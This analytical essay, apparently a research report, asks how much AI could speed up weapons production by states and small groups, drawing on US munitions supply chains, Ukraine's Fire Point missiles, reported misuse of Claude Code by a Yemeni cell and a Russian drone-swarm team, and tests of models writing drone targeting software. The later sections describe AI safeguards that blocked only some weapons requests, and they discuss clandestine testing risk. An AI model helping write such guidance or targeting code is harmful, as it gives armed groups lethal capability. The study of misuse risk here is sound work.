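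*Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the inspector general calls shell bodies "the limiting factor", and the plant-by-plant figures mostly support this. The three plants other than Mesquite should together make 71,000 bodies a month. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, so without Mesquite about half of that capacity would go unused. However, the three plants were already making about 46,000 bodies a month in March, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Bodies may keep the Army from its goal, but in March something else, probably filling and packing, seems to have been limiting output. Under the Army's current plan, Mesquite would make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers would add 9,000 by December 2028. The total would then reach 100,000 a month, more than three years late.

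*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles that the US Army manages and tries to explain why their output varied so widely. Between 2022 and 2024, production of the PAC-3 more than doubled, while production of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, rose by 40% and that of the Javelin anti-tank missile rose by 14%. Production of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, barely started. Complexity does not explain the pattern, because the PAC-3 is the most advanced of the four. Money doesn't either, because the Pentagon placed orders for all four within months.

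Loidolt argues that the two successful missiles did better because the Army had been buying them steadily before the war. Those orders had paid for a factory extension, a second source of rocket motors and stocks of chips that were going out of production. He compared only four missiles and did not choose them at random. Steady orders also maintain suppliers, workers and test equipment at the same time, so his comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. But it suggests that money spent after a crisis begins takes years to produce missiles.

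### The same few suppliers

A missile maker depends on hundreds of smaller firms, and often on only one for a particular part. Loidolt cites a Pentagon study of 35 important munitions from the 2010s, which found that 98% of the critical components made by lower-level suppliers had a single source. As an invented example, if a missile needed 20 such parts and each independently had a 98% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all 20 arriving on time would be only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Using AI to improve final assembly would not change that figure.

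Solid rocket motors are among the parts in shortest supply. The number of US makers fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and Shalom adds that competing makers often buy from the same suppliers. A second motor factory helps little if both lack the same chemical. Explosives are also scarce, and in November 2024 the Army agreed to spend up to $435 million on a plant to restore American production of TNT, the main filling for 155 mm shells, after a gap of decades (U.S. Army, 2024). One foundry makes all the titanium castings for American howitzers, and one ageing arsenal makes the barrels. The Army is looking for companies that can make up to ten more barrels a month within three years (Military Times, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*, 2026).

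Electronics cause trouble because commercial chips go out of production much sooner than missiles do, so the missile maker has to buy a lifetime supply or redesign the part and test it again. Testing can also limit production. Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence* describes a new Javelin test station that will test four seekers (the parts that find the target) at once instead of one.

Rare-earth magnets are the clearest case of a supply controlled by a foreign government. Guided weapons use them in small motors and sensors, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's output. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. That October it announced broader rules that would generally deny licences to foreign military users, but it suspended those rules in November under a trade truce with the United States. The Pentagon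 also has its own rules against Chinese material. In 2022 it stopped accepting F-35 fighters because a magnet in a pump contained a Chinese alloy, and it resumed only after granting a waiver.

Workers are scarce too. The 2026 report card of the Ronald Reagan Institute, a Washington policy centre, estimates that 29% of the aerospace and defence workforce is close to retirement. Firms could train more people and build spare capacity, but they would lose money if orders then fell sharply, as they usually have after wars. CNAS's *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), by an employee of a defence technology company, argues that firms hesitate to hire or build without guaranteed long-term orders. The government has not made its needs easy to predict. Peck's *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found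 no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements.

### Stinger and Fogbank

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States had not bought a Stinger missile for 18 years, and the production line had run only occasionally, for foreign customers. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. According to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), the manufacturer brought back retired engineers, some in their seventies, to teach its staff from Carter-era blueprints. Some seeker parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Janes reported that the new sensor would have to pass qualification tests before it could go into a missile.

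The Pentagon ordered replacement Stinger missiles in May 2022 and did not expect them until at least mid-2026. The retired engineers were teaching by June 2023. If only skill had been missing, new missiles would probably have followed much sooner, so most of the remaining delay seems to have come from parts, tests and a shortage of rocket motors. An AI might have helped with the redesign, and perhaps with the teaching if someone had recorded what the old assemblers did. It would have helped less with the qualification tests, which use real hardware. In July 2026, Raytheon announced plans to double its Stinger production capacity with European partners (Raytheon, 2026).

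Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in 1989 and closed the plant, but needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the surviving records, but the product was not right. According to a Los Alamos laboratory account, modern cleaning had removed an impurity from one ingredient, and the original workers had never known that the material needed it. The Fogbank problems delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost an extra $69 million.

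When Fogbank was first made, nobody knew that it depended on an impurity that happened to be in one ingredient, although writers often describe this as lost tacit knowledge. Retired workers could not have explained it, and neither could an AI trained on their records. Fogbank therefore supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about the gaps in written protocols. An AI might still have shortened the search by suggesting which differences between old and new samples to test, but engineers would have needed the samples, the equipment and a working plant to check its suggestions.

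### What AI has done for factories so far

There is little direct evidence on how much AI speeds up munitions production. The Reagan Institute expects AI tools to help with the labour shortage but gives no measurement. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by the economists McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, provides the best evidence on ordinary factories, using US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. It found that firms tended to become less productive just after adopting AI, because they had to reorganise around it, and that early adopters later did better. The data end in 2021, so they are weak evidence about today's models, which can write machine code and plan work for themselves. The initial loss of productivity from reorganising will probably remain a problem, especially for a plant that cannot stop production to reorganise.

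Mesquite shows that automation does not fix an unproven process. A capable model might have found the fault sooner from the line's data, or identified the risk before the Army bought the machines, but some Army officials already knew the plan was risky and accepted it. AI could also help a government map its suppliers. Shalom writes that 84% of the largest contractors can't see beyond their direct suppliers, and a model could search purchase records for parts that many weapons share. The Pentagon would then know sooner where to spend its money, but it would still have to wait for someone to build the capacity.

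### Whether these limits bind a small group

Most of the delays in this section come from the need to produce large quantities. The Army's goal of 100,000 shells a month is more than two a minute, day and night, so a group that wanted ten devices would need less than five minutes of that output. It would not need a long-term contract before hiring anyone. It also would not have to satisfy inspectors, which is a large part of the work that slows a government down.

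Some of the rejected hardware in these cases would have worked. Investigators found leaking primers in some of the new tank rounds, but an Army representative told them such rounds could still function, though they might make the tanks more expensive to maintain. The F-35 flew with a Chinese alloy that broke a purchasing rule. It is harder to tell at Mesquite, because the government blacked out the technical details. The bodies may have been useless, or may only have missed a tolerance that a less demanding buyer would ignore.

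A shortage by itself also does little to stop a small group, which needs little material. When Minden closed, reserves and imports kept most of the American ammunition industry supplied for nearly two years. Supplies on that scale could easily meet the needs of a few dozen people. A sole supplier is therefore a barrier to a small group only if somebody checks who is buying or guards the stock against theft.

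The objection doesn't apply to Fogbank, because the engineers there could not make even a first good batch. The Stinger's seeker is a similar case. An experienced manufacturer with the blueprints could not keep making it once the parts ran out, and a small group would do no better unless it obtained a finished seeker. These two cases apply to small groups better than the rest of the evidence does, because a component that depends on a special process or an unobtainable part is hard to make even in small numbers. This difficulty affects advanced seekers and warhead materials much more than simple casings. A group that wants to keep fighting also faces the limits on volume, which is why Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese parts and the Houthis on smuggled missile components.

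AI could speed up weapons work more for a group that doesn't have to meet an army's requirements. In an invented example, a government programme spends 20% of its time on design, 20% on obtaining materials and building the weapon, and 60% on certification and setting up mass production. If AI made design instantaneous, the programme would run 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast. A group that skipped certification and mass production would spend half its time on design, so the same AI would make it 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast. Slow progress in munitions factories, even those that use AI heavily, would therefore be weak evidence that AI does little for people who want a few crude weapons.

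## Ukraine's drone and missile start-ups

In 2003 Bruce Simpson, an internet developer in New Zealand, set out to build a cruise missile in his garage with $5,000 and legal, off-the-shelf parts, because American military experts had disputed his claim that this would be easy. By June he had test-fired several jet engines, according to AFP's *New Zealand man building cruise missile in garage, posting details on Net* (2003). He said he had enquiries from Pakistan, China and Lebanon, and that an Iranian company linked to the missile industry wanted to invest. AFP's *Iran Woos New Zealand DIY Cruise Missile Builder* (2003) reports that he turned the Iranians down, and that the tax department then bankrupted him over unpaid taxes. He gave up the project and blamed pressure from his government.

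The authorities stopped Simpson before he ran short of parts. But his case is weak evidence that one person can build a working missile, because an engine that runs on a bench is still far from being a weapon that reaches its target. Twenty years later, young Ukrainian firms began similar work with their government's support, and their work provides much better evidence.

### Drones by the million

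Ukraine makes far more drones than Western arms industries do. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) puts its output at 10,000 to 20,000 a day, or roughly 3.7 to 7.3 million a year. President Zelensky expects ten million in 2026. A Pentagon plan from December 2025, by comparison, aimed for 300,000 by 2027. The Ukrainian totals are only a rough guide, because they come from a government at war and count a small quadcopter and a long-range strike aircraft as one drone each. Use has also grown. Ferguson reports more than 800,000 successful strikes in 2025, or about 67,000 a month, and nearly 180,000 targets hit in May 2026 alone.

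The smallest attack drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Larger ones cost far more, but the average is still low by military standards. In June 2026 Britain committed £752 million to a package of more than 150,000 drones, over 350 air-defence missiles and some radars (Savić, 2026, *UK Commits to £752M to Supply Ukraine With 150,000 Drones, Air Defense*). Even if all the money were spent on the drones, they would average about £5,000 each.

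Workshops could start with little capital because they could already buy the components that were hard to make. The makers of phones, toys and racing drones had made cameras, motors, batteries and radios cheaper, and volunteers had written free autopilot software for model aircraft. A new firm had to choose parts, make them work together and keep updating the design as Russian jamming changed. Ferguson writes that product cycles now last weeks because drone makers and programmers deal directly with combat units.

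Many of the parts came from China, which dominates the world's drone industry. Ukrainian firms have been trying to replace them. Fire Point, which makes long-range drones, now produces more than 97% of the engine components for its two main models, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Fire Point Establishes In-House Production of Engines for Long-Range Drones*. The company admits it cannot yet be fully independent in expertise or materials.

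Percentages like this can mislead, because an electric motor wound in Ukraine still needs rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China. If two drones need the same imported magnet, a cut in supply stops production of both, even if one is 97% Ukrainian and the other 50%. Domestic production gives a maker real protection only once it covers the parts that have no other source.

### A missile from a start-up

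Hobbyists could already build small drones, but cruise missiles that carry a warhead of about a tonne for hundreds of kilometres had come from established arms industries. Fire Point's Flamingo therefore attracted a lot of attention when it appeared in August 2025.

Fire Point began in a garage after Russia's full-scale invasion. In TWZ's *Ukraine’s Fire Point CEO On How It’s Making Missiles And Drones*, its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, who trained as an architect, says the founders designed their first drone to carry old Soviet bombs, which Ukraine supposedly had in huge numbers. The stockpile turned out to be a rumour, but the drone was useful anyway. As production grew, the firm kept running short of components and set up workshops to make them, until it had enough of an industry around it to attempt a missile. Terekh says the missile took one year to create.

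Fire Point has since grown too large to count as a small group. Delo.ua reported in August 2026 that the company had 6,000 employees, up from 3,500 at the end of 2025, and worked at 83 sites in Ukraine. According to Rozouvan in *Eurosatory 2026*, Fire Point's weapons account for around 60% of Ukraine's deep strikes inside Russia, though most of these are drone attacks.

The company says the Flamingo can fly 3,000 km. Zelensky repeated the figure when he confirmed the tests, and called the missile Ukraine's most successful so far (Barton, *Zelensky confirms Flamingo cruise missile tests and production plans*). Outsiders have confirmed flights of a little under half that distance, and *How good is Ukraine's Flamingo missile?* (Katola, 2026) reports hits on Russian plants up to 1,400 km away. The company's claim could still be true, because a missile flies further than the straight-line distance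 when it avoids air defences, and Ukraine may not have needed the full range.

Accuracy has been a more serious problem. Ukrainska Pravda's *Where is Flamingo?* (2026) compared launch videos and military reports with satellite pictures taken after each attack. It found 23 launches up to the end of March 2026. Six missiles reached the target area, but only two definitely hit their targets. Konyk's *Number of confirmed Flamingo missile hits rises to six, says OSINT analyst* (2026) gives an updated count by the same analyst, and Katola reports a later one.

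| Count published | Known launches | Confirmed hits | Share of all known launches | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (Ukrainska Pravda) | 23 | 2 | 9% | |
| June 2026 (Konyk) | 39 | 6 | 15% | 4 hits, 16 launches |
| November 2026 (Katola) | 53 | 12 | 23% | 6 hits, 14 launches |

The last column suggests faster improvement than the running total does. If the counts are comparable, roughly two in five of the most recent launches hit their targets, against one in eleven at the start. The numbers are small and analysts sometimes confirm a hit late, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the improvement is fairly clear. Even a single attack can be hard to judge. *Flamingo Cruise Missile Sees First Combat Use*, published in the newsletter Missile Matters, concluded from early satellite images that the first strike, in Crimea, had destroyed part of a Russian security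 post. Ukrainska Pravda later found that the one missile known to have arrived had landed in the water, and that nobody could tell which weapon had damaged the building.

### How many missiles Fire Point makes

Fire Point's statements about output are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 Terekh said the firm made about two missiles a day and planned to make seven a day by October, according to the Kyiv Post. In March 2026 her co-founder, the chief designer Denys Shtilerman, said in an interview that it made three a day, according to RBC-Ukraine. By July he was calling three a day a target for the end of the year (bne IntelliNews, *Ukrainian missile-maker Fire Point targets 90 long-range missiles a month*, 2026). In August Terekh told TWZ that the plant could make seven a day but had never run at full capacity.

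Three missiles a day from mid-March to late November would come to about 770. Analysts found about 30 launches in that period. Most launches may well go unseen, but even if open sources missed nine in ten, the total would be only about 300. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, concluded in July that public data did not support three a day, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko si může oddechnout, střelám Flamingo chybí motory* ("Russia can breathe easy, Flamingo missiles lack engines").

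The Ukrainian army has since confirmed that the promised expansion did not happen. On 2 December 2026 Colonel Serhii Musiienko of the General Staff said that the missile arrives in separate batches, and that its effect would be much greater if Ukraine could fire 20 or 30 at once. This makes a large hidden stockpile unlikely. RBC-Ukraine's report of his briefing attributes the low output to limited production capacity and trouble getting components. Terekh blames a lack of orders while Ukraine waited for a European Union loan. Both sides have a reason to favour their own explanation, but Fire Point itself reportedly told Reuters in April that engines were its main bottleneck.

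The first missiles flew on used Soviet engines made for training jets. These were cheap and immediately available, and an engine near the end of its life is good enough for a single flight. But the supply is finite, which limits how many missiles can be built. Fire Point eased this limit by designing the missile to take different engines, and it has now used five types. It also spent more than a year and a half developing its own engine with the bureau that designed the Soviet one decades earlier. In August 2026 it was assembling the first ten prototypes. Terekh says an engine is harder to make than a missile, which fits China's experience.

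Solid rocket fuel is another difficulty. Denmark lifted more than 20 legal barriers so that Fire Point could build a fuel plant there, but the original building failed safety requirements. This delayed the plant until late 2027 and could triple its cost (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine’s Flamingo missile maker’s new Danish plant delayed to 2027*). A Russian strike also destroyed a large production line for Fire Point's Flamingo missile, and the company then moved production, according to bluewin's *Kiev's wonder weapon was slowed down for a long time*.

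Hoffmann's Ukrainian-language analysis from July 2026, *Чи починає крилата ракета FP-5 "Фламінго" демонструвати результат?* ("Is the FP-5 Flamingo cruise missile starting to show results?"), reviews ten documented attacks and finds that results were improving. He still considers the Flamingo Ukraine's most promising heavy missile, despite its limited accuracy, the shortage of engines and the gap between claimed and real output. That seems fair, since a company that did not exist before 2022 now has a missile that has hit factories deep inside Russia, though it has not achieved the mass production it advertised.

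### What made it possible

Fire Point designed its weapons from the start to be cheap and produced in large numbers. Terekh can block any idea from the chief designer that the factory could not mass-produce. Shtilerman likewise cares more about affordable parts than about appearance, and the Flamingo costs about half as much to make as its American equivalent, according to 24 Kanal's *Українська компанія Fire Point може виробляти до 90 легендарних ракет "Фламінго" щомісяця*, citing The Atlantic. The firm's figures deserve some caution because Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau has been investigating whether it overstated the value of components or the number of drones it delivered, as Terajima reports for the Kyiv Independent. Fire Point confirms the investigation and denies the accusations.

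Constant testing in combat probably mattered as much as the design. After each mission, Fire Point reviews how the weapon coped with jamming and air defences, then changes the software. Peacetime manufacturers pay for each test and may wait months for a range, while Fire Point gets a result from every attack. Its customer also accepts a missile that often misses, which an army buying in peacetime would probably have rejected in early 2026.

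Fire Point's first drone dates from 2023, when AI models were poor at engineering, so AI can't explain how the company started. Terekh says Fire Point now uses AI a lot in software development and as a technical consultant. She doesn't estimate how much time this saves, so outsiders can't tell whether AI made a large difference. The case shows that a determined team could overcome much of the knowledge barrier with ordinary engineers and commercial parts. AI should therefore help a similar team most with the parts of the work that are still slow, which for the Flamingo have recently been engines, fuel and money.

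Ukraine also had remnants of the Soviet missile industry to build on. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine closing the missile gap on Russia from a standing start* (2026) reports that the Soviet Union built the SS-18, one of its most powerful intercontinental missiles, in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and that Ukraine gave up its missile-production base after independence. But the engine design bureau and a factory for solid rocket fuel survived, so "standing start" is an overstatement. Hoffmann writes in The Insider that modest post-Soviet capabilities grew into a wartime centre of improvisation.

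Fire Point's FP-7 ballistic missile also builds on this inheritance. Ukraine announced the missile's first combat use on 1 October 2026, according to UNN's *Russians are terribly afraid of this missile*. Musiienko says the company adapted an existing Soviet-designed air-defence missile to hit ground targets. A start-up in a country without such missiles could not have done this.

### What the state supplied

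Ukraine's government is the main customer for the country's drone and missile firms, and foreign governments provide much of the money. Britain and Germany help finance Fire Point. The company also relies on the state for things it could not get with money alone.

Explosives are one. In 2025 warheads were the only component of the Flamingo that Fire Point contracted out entirely, the Kyiv Post reported. Britain has bought explosives for Ukrainian strike drones, but UA.News' *Britain Purchased Fake C4 Explosives Worth Millions of Pounds for Ukraine* relays a Financial Times investigation which found that some of the material may have lacked a key military ingredient. The seller denies this. If a defence ministry with its own laboratory can be unsure what it has bought, a secret buyer would be even less sure.

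The state also eased its rules. Terekh says that a team led by Mykhailo Fedorov, who was briefly defence minister in 2026, removed a lot of red tape in 2023, and she thinks this made Ukraine's weapons industry what it is. Musiienko says that the Flamingo is officially a drone because drones are much easier to get approved than missiles. Ukraine also treats Fire Point's factories as a national secret, whereas Simpson had no such help from his government, which pursued him for tax.

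Soldiers do much of the remaining work. A specially trained unit of a Ukrainian missile brigade has carried out almost all the Flamingo launches of 2026, and the General Staff plans every one. Terekh says the missile's performance is half technical perfection and half "the art of mission planning". On 17 November 2026 a Flamingo damaged the railway on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. LB.ua reports that both an independent analyst and Zelensky confirmed the hit. But this success owed as much to a military campaign as to a start-up. The missile was one of eleven types of weapon used in the operation, and Ukrainian forces had first destroyed radars and air defences along the way, according to RBC-Ukraine.

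### How much would remain for a clandestine group

Small drones need very little of this support. The parts are consumer goods, the software is free, and a few people can assemble and fly the drones. Ferguson argues that drone designs, printers, explosives and open-weight models are already too widespread, and too easy to hide, for anyone to control fully. He is surely right about designs and software. Access to explosives varies more because many governments control them closely, and a group would need far more of them for a missile the size of the Flamingo than for a small drone.

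A clandestine group that wanted to build a large missile would lack most of what made Fire Point work. It would have no army to supply targets and explosives, and no customer paying for its early failures. It would also have to hide from the local police, whereas Fire Point is hiding from a foreign enemy and has its own government's help. Even with that help, Fire Point has to spread production over dozens of places and make important components in more than one of them, and Terekh says the logistics are "hell".

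Testing shows the difference most clearly, because each flight could expose a small group to the authorities, whereas Russia already knows that Ukraine is attacking it. In an invented example where each test flight has a 10% chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that they have noticed after ten flights is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If AI simulation let the group manage with five flights, the chance would fall to 41%, which is still a large risk. With 53 flights, the number of known Flamingo launches, discovery would be almost certain.

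A group that aimed for a much smaller missile than the Flamingo, with a short range and a light warhead, as Simpson did, would need fewer resources and less testing. The Ukrainian case is strong evidence that people outside the traditional arms industry can design advanced weapons quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can produce large ones without a state.

Ferguson expects AI and drones to favour major powers over smaller rivals, because the largest drone forces will need factories and data centres that only a big economy can afford. His argument is about wars between armies. It gives little reason to worry less about terrorism, because a group that wants to carry out a few attacks doesn't need to outproduce its enemy.

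### Skills that leave the war zone

Ukraine has also trained a very large number of people to build, fly and repair armed drones. Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters carry such skills out of war zones, including a sense of how to evade countermeasures, and that open AI tools do not teach this. They judge with moderate confidence that this transfer is likely to make catastrophic terrorist attempts more successful in the near term, but unlikely to make them more frequent. Fighters have many places to learn such skills. Researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

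Terekh's account of her work supports the idea that recent experience is valuable. She used to think it was enough to study feedback from the front and adapt. Now she tries to predict how Russian jamming will change and prepare a countermeasure in advance, and she estimates that about 80% of her forecasts are right. Public documents would contain little about last month's jamming, so a model trained only on them, however good at radio theory, would be less help with it than someone who had just left a drone unit.

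The evidence that other armed groups have learned from Ukraine is too weak to support the argument. The surge in Mexican cartels' drone attacks began in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, so the cartels must have learned the basics elsewhere. Reports that cartel members trained in Ukraine's International Legion began with one specialist publication, which wrote that Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating alleged infiltration. Some of them may plausibly have learned useful skills there, but there is no public data on how many returned or what they did next.

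AI could also make some of this human skill unnecessary, which comparisons between veterans and chatbots tend to leave out. Flying a small attack drone takes practice, but software can increasingly do part of the pilot's job. Fire Point's drones already use AI to match the ground below to a map and to keep following a target when the radio link fails, although Terekh says a human still makes the final decision. Ferguson expects falling chip prices to put similar abilities into every drone. A veteran can train only a limited number of pilots, but anyone who obtains a working program can copy it, as the Khan network's customers could copy its electronic files.

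Armed groups that work with a foreign government may gain most from AI. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten the decades of training, supply and funding that a state normally needs to build a proxy force. This is their least confident claim about terrorism, because there are no precedents. But such a group might already have the hardware and some experienced people, so AI would only have to supply the missing software skills.

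## An engineering cell in Yemen that used AI to write guidance software

An armed group that already has missiles and a foreign sponsor may need little from AI except software. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed what seems to be such a case in a threat report. According to the report, engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Such a vehicle separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound.

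The cell worked with Claude Code, a version of the model that writes and runs programs on the user's computer. One copy wrote the code, a second did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the engineers were asking Claude to help them find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the cell, but the engineers had already built an offline simulation toolkit that does not need Claude.

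A single failed test is weak evidence about the quality of the software. Even Livermore's professional designers failed in their first two nuclear tests. A rocket can fail because of its motor, body or wiring as well as its code, and the cause of this failure is not public.

How quickly the engineers went back to Claude is more informative, because it shows where AI fits into a round of testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building and firing a rocket takes four weeks and working out what went wrong takes two. If AI cuts the second part to a day, each round takes 29 days instead of 42, and the team learns about 1.4 times as fast. Building and firing now take 28 of those 29 days, so an even better model would save little more time.

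### Hardware and expertise the cell already had

Anthropic describes four cases in which people used Claude to develop weapons or their targeting software. It says the people in all four cases already had access to, and expertise in, the hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) they worked with. This makes the Yemeni cell very different from the beginner with a chatbot described in most warnings about AI.

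JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* suggests that the cell's members could not program, since "vibecoding" means producing software with AI without knowing how to program. Anthropic wrote only that Claude took the place of human software engineers. The cell may have had no programmers, or a few and wanted more. Either way, an experienced rocket engineer can often tell when a simulated flight looks wrong without being able to read the code, whereas the novices in the biology trial often could not recognise a bad plan.

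Anthropic did not name the organisation behind the cell. The news agency AP noted that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen, and Harisi (2026), in *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software*, directly attributed the work to the rebels. That is probably right, since it is hard to see who else could run three missile programmes there. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons. He did not directly deny that anyone in the movement used Claude, and he would have had good reason to deny it.

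If the cell did belong to the Houthis, it had far more support than a small group would. The National's *How Houthis gained enough firepower to be major military force* (2026) puts their arsenal at several hundred ballistic missiles and probably fewer than 1,000 drones. Iran sent engineers to train Houthi specialists to assemble missiles, and Baraa Shiban, an expert on the movement at RUSI, says Iranian Revolutionary Guards are still embedded with them. The Houthis also smuggle in the parts they cannot make.

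The Houthis also had an existing missile with a range of 1,800 km, according to The National's *Houthis make ‘major leap’ building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (2026). The cell was aiming for 2,000 km, only about 11% further. The case therefore cannot show how much AI would help a few dozen people with no territory, no stock of missiles and no foreign advisers.

### A freelance team in Russia

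The same threat report describes a team in Russia that was closer to a small group. Anthropic thinks the team was a few freelance specialists who did both civilian and military work and were not part of the Russian state. In mid-May 2026 they began using Claude to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. They wanted the drones to choose targets, including people, and attack them without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, which is well short of a working swarm.

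This team was not fully independent either. Anthropic found links to a regional university with a federal research centre. The team also claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

The two projects differ in how much of the work was software. A small drone's body, motors and battery are consumer goods, so most of what a swarm needs beyond them is code. A ballistic missile needs a large motor, fuel, a strong body and somewhere to launch it. In the time model from the first section, if software were 70% of the work on a swarm and AI did it ten times as fast, total time would fall to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original, making the project 2.7 times as fast. If software were 15% of the work on a missile, total time would fall to 0.85 + 0.015 = 0.865, making the project less than 1.2 times as fast. These percentages are invented,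 but AI probably does speed up work on a swarm more than work on a missile. The Russian drone case is therefore more worrying where small groups are concerned, although the Yemeni missiles attracted most of the attention.

Neither case shows how common such projects are. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel misuse it found, and its six conventional-weapons cases came from eight months of monitoring.

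### How well models do on their own

On the day it disclosed these cases, Anthropic published its tests of how well models write flight software without human help. Each model received a written brief, a simulated small drone with a camera, and a fixed number of launches. It wrote the software and could revise it between launches based on the results.

In the main test, the drone had to fly into a vehicle on a road. The researchers tested four of Anthropic's own models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. They varied how the vehicle moved, how clearly it stood out and what surrounded it, which gave nine settings. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in every setting, or 540 launches in all.

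| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Vehicle in dull colours | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Opus 5's overall hit rate was 20%, but its results varied widely between settings. In 60 launches per setting, it hit the parked vehicle about 48 times and the moving one about 28 times, which together made up roughly 70% of its 108 hits in the whole test. If the researchers had included more hard settings, the average would have been lower even though the model's ability was the same.

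Small differences between models also mean little. Launches within a trial share much of the same software, so the 60 launches in a setting amount to only five independent attempts. A single trial in which nothing worked would lower a model's score for that setting by up to 20 percentage points. Luck could easily explain a gap between 80% and 70%, but not one between 80% and 5%.

The scores also count launches made while a model was still getting its software to work. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83%. The finished software for the parked vehicle may therefore have hit more than 80% of the time, and a group that wanted to use it would care only about the finished version.

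Opus 5 beat the two Mythos models, although they did better at several other tasks in the same publication. The researchers attribute this partly to working habits. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its code between launches, while Mythos Preview changed 25%. Opus 5 was also the only one to build a rough model of the drone and test its software on it before using up a launch. Engineers usually learn this discipline on the job, so the result is a small piece of evidence that AI models can pick up some tacit skill, at least where all the work happens on a computer.

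The researchers ran two other kinds of test. In one, the drone had to drop a load on a target, and the weaker models did much better. Against a stationary target, Kimi K3 was accurate enough on 83% of its flights and Opus 5 on nearly all. Against a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 was accurate enough on 53% and Opus 5 on 76%. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 fell to 28% and Kimi K3 to almost zero. In the other test, the drone had to reach a destination while its satellite navigation failed or gave false readings. Kimi K3 flew well with a good signal but ended up more than 100 metres away whenever there was interference. Opus 5 arrived on about a third of its flights when the signal simply dropped out, and no model succeeded on the hardest setting.

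### Why real results could be better or worse

The simulation made the task easier than it would be in real life, so the scores look better than a real drone's would. The simulated scenery was much simpler than a real road, which gave the software less to cope with than real camera footage would. The simulated drone presumably also behaved more consistently than one assembled by hand from cheap parts.

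Other features of the test made it harder than real life. Dull or camouflaged vehicles were harder to pick out in the simulation, and real drones often carry better cameras or more than one. Some also have equipment dedicated to the task that caused most of the failures in the harder settings. The models had no internet access, no existing software to adapt and no human partner to catch obvious mistakes. The researchers therefore regard the results as a lower bound.

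Opus 5's performance alone is a fair floor for the software, since a competent person working with it should normally do at least as well, but it is not a floor for a finished weapon. A group's software could score 80% in simulation while its drone never leaves the ground because of a bad solder joint. The rocket test in Yemen illustrates this, since the cell simulated flights before it launched anything.

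The tests also did not measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. An engineer who could already write software that hits a parked vehicle would gain time but little new ability from Opus 5. Someone who cannot program would gain a great deal, provided they could get the software working on a real drone. Researchers could measure the difference by giving both kinds of people the same simulated task, with and without a model, as Active Site did for laboratory work in biology. Such a trial would cost less than the biology one because it needs no laboratory. The results would be sensitive, so they might never be published.

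### Whether AI bypassed the expertise barrier

In *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier*, a November 2026 article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Akash Shah calls the Yemeni case the first publicly documented one, at this scale, in which a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial coding agent. Shah thinks a shortage of qualified software engineers has kept such groups from pursuing advanced weapons like guided rockets. He sees the Russian team as a sign that other groups will follow.

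Shah's narrower claim fits Anthropic's account well. The cell gave Claude much of its software work, which would normally have needed several specialists. His wider claim is harder to accept. The Houthis already had Iranian-made missiles that can adjust their course in flight, so a lack of programmers had not stopped them from getting guided weapons. Shah also writes that the cell used AI to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles, but the public evidence so far shows only a stated goal and one failed rocket test. A missile's range depends largely on its motor and fuel, and software can extend it only a little.

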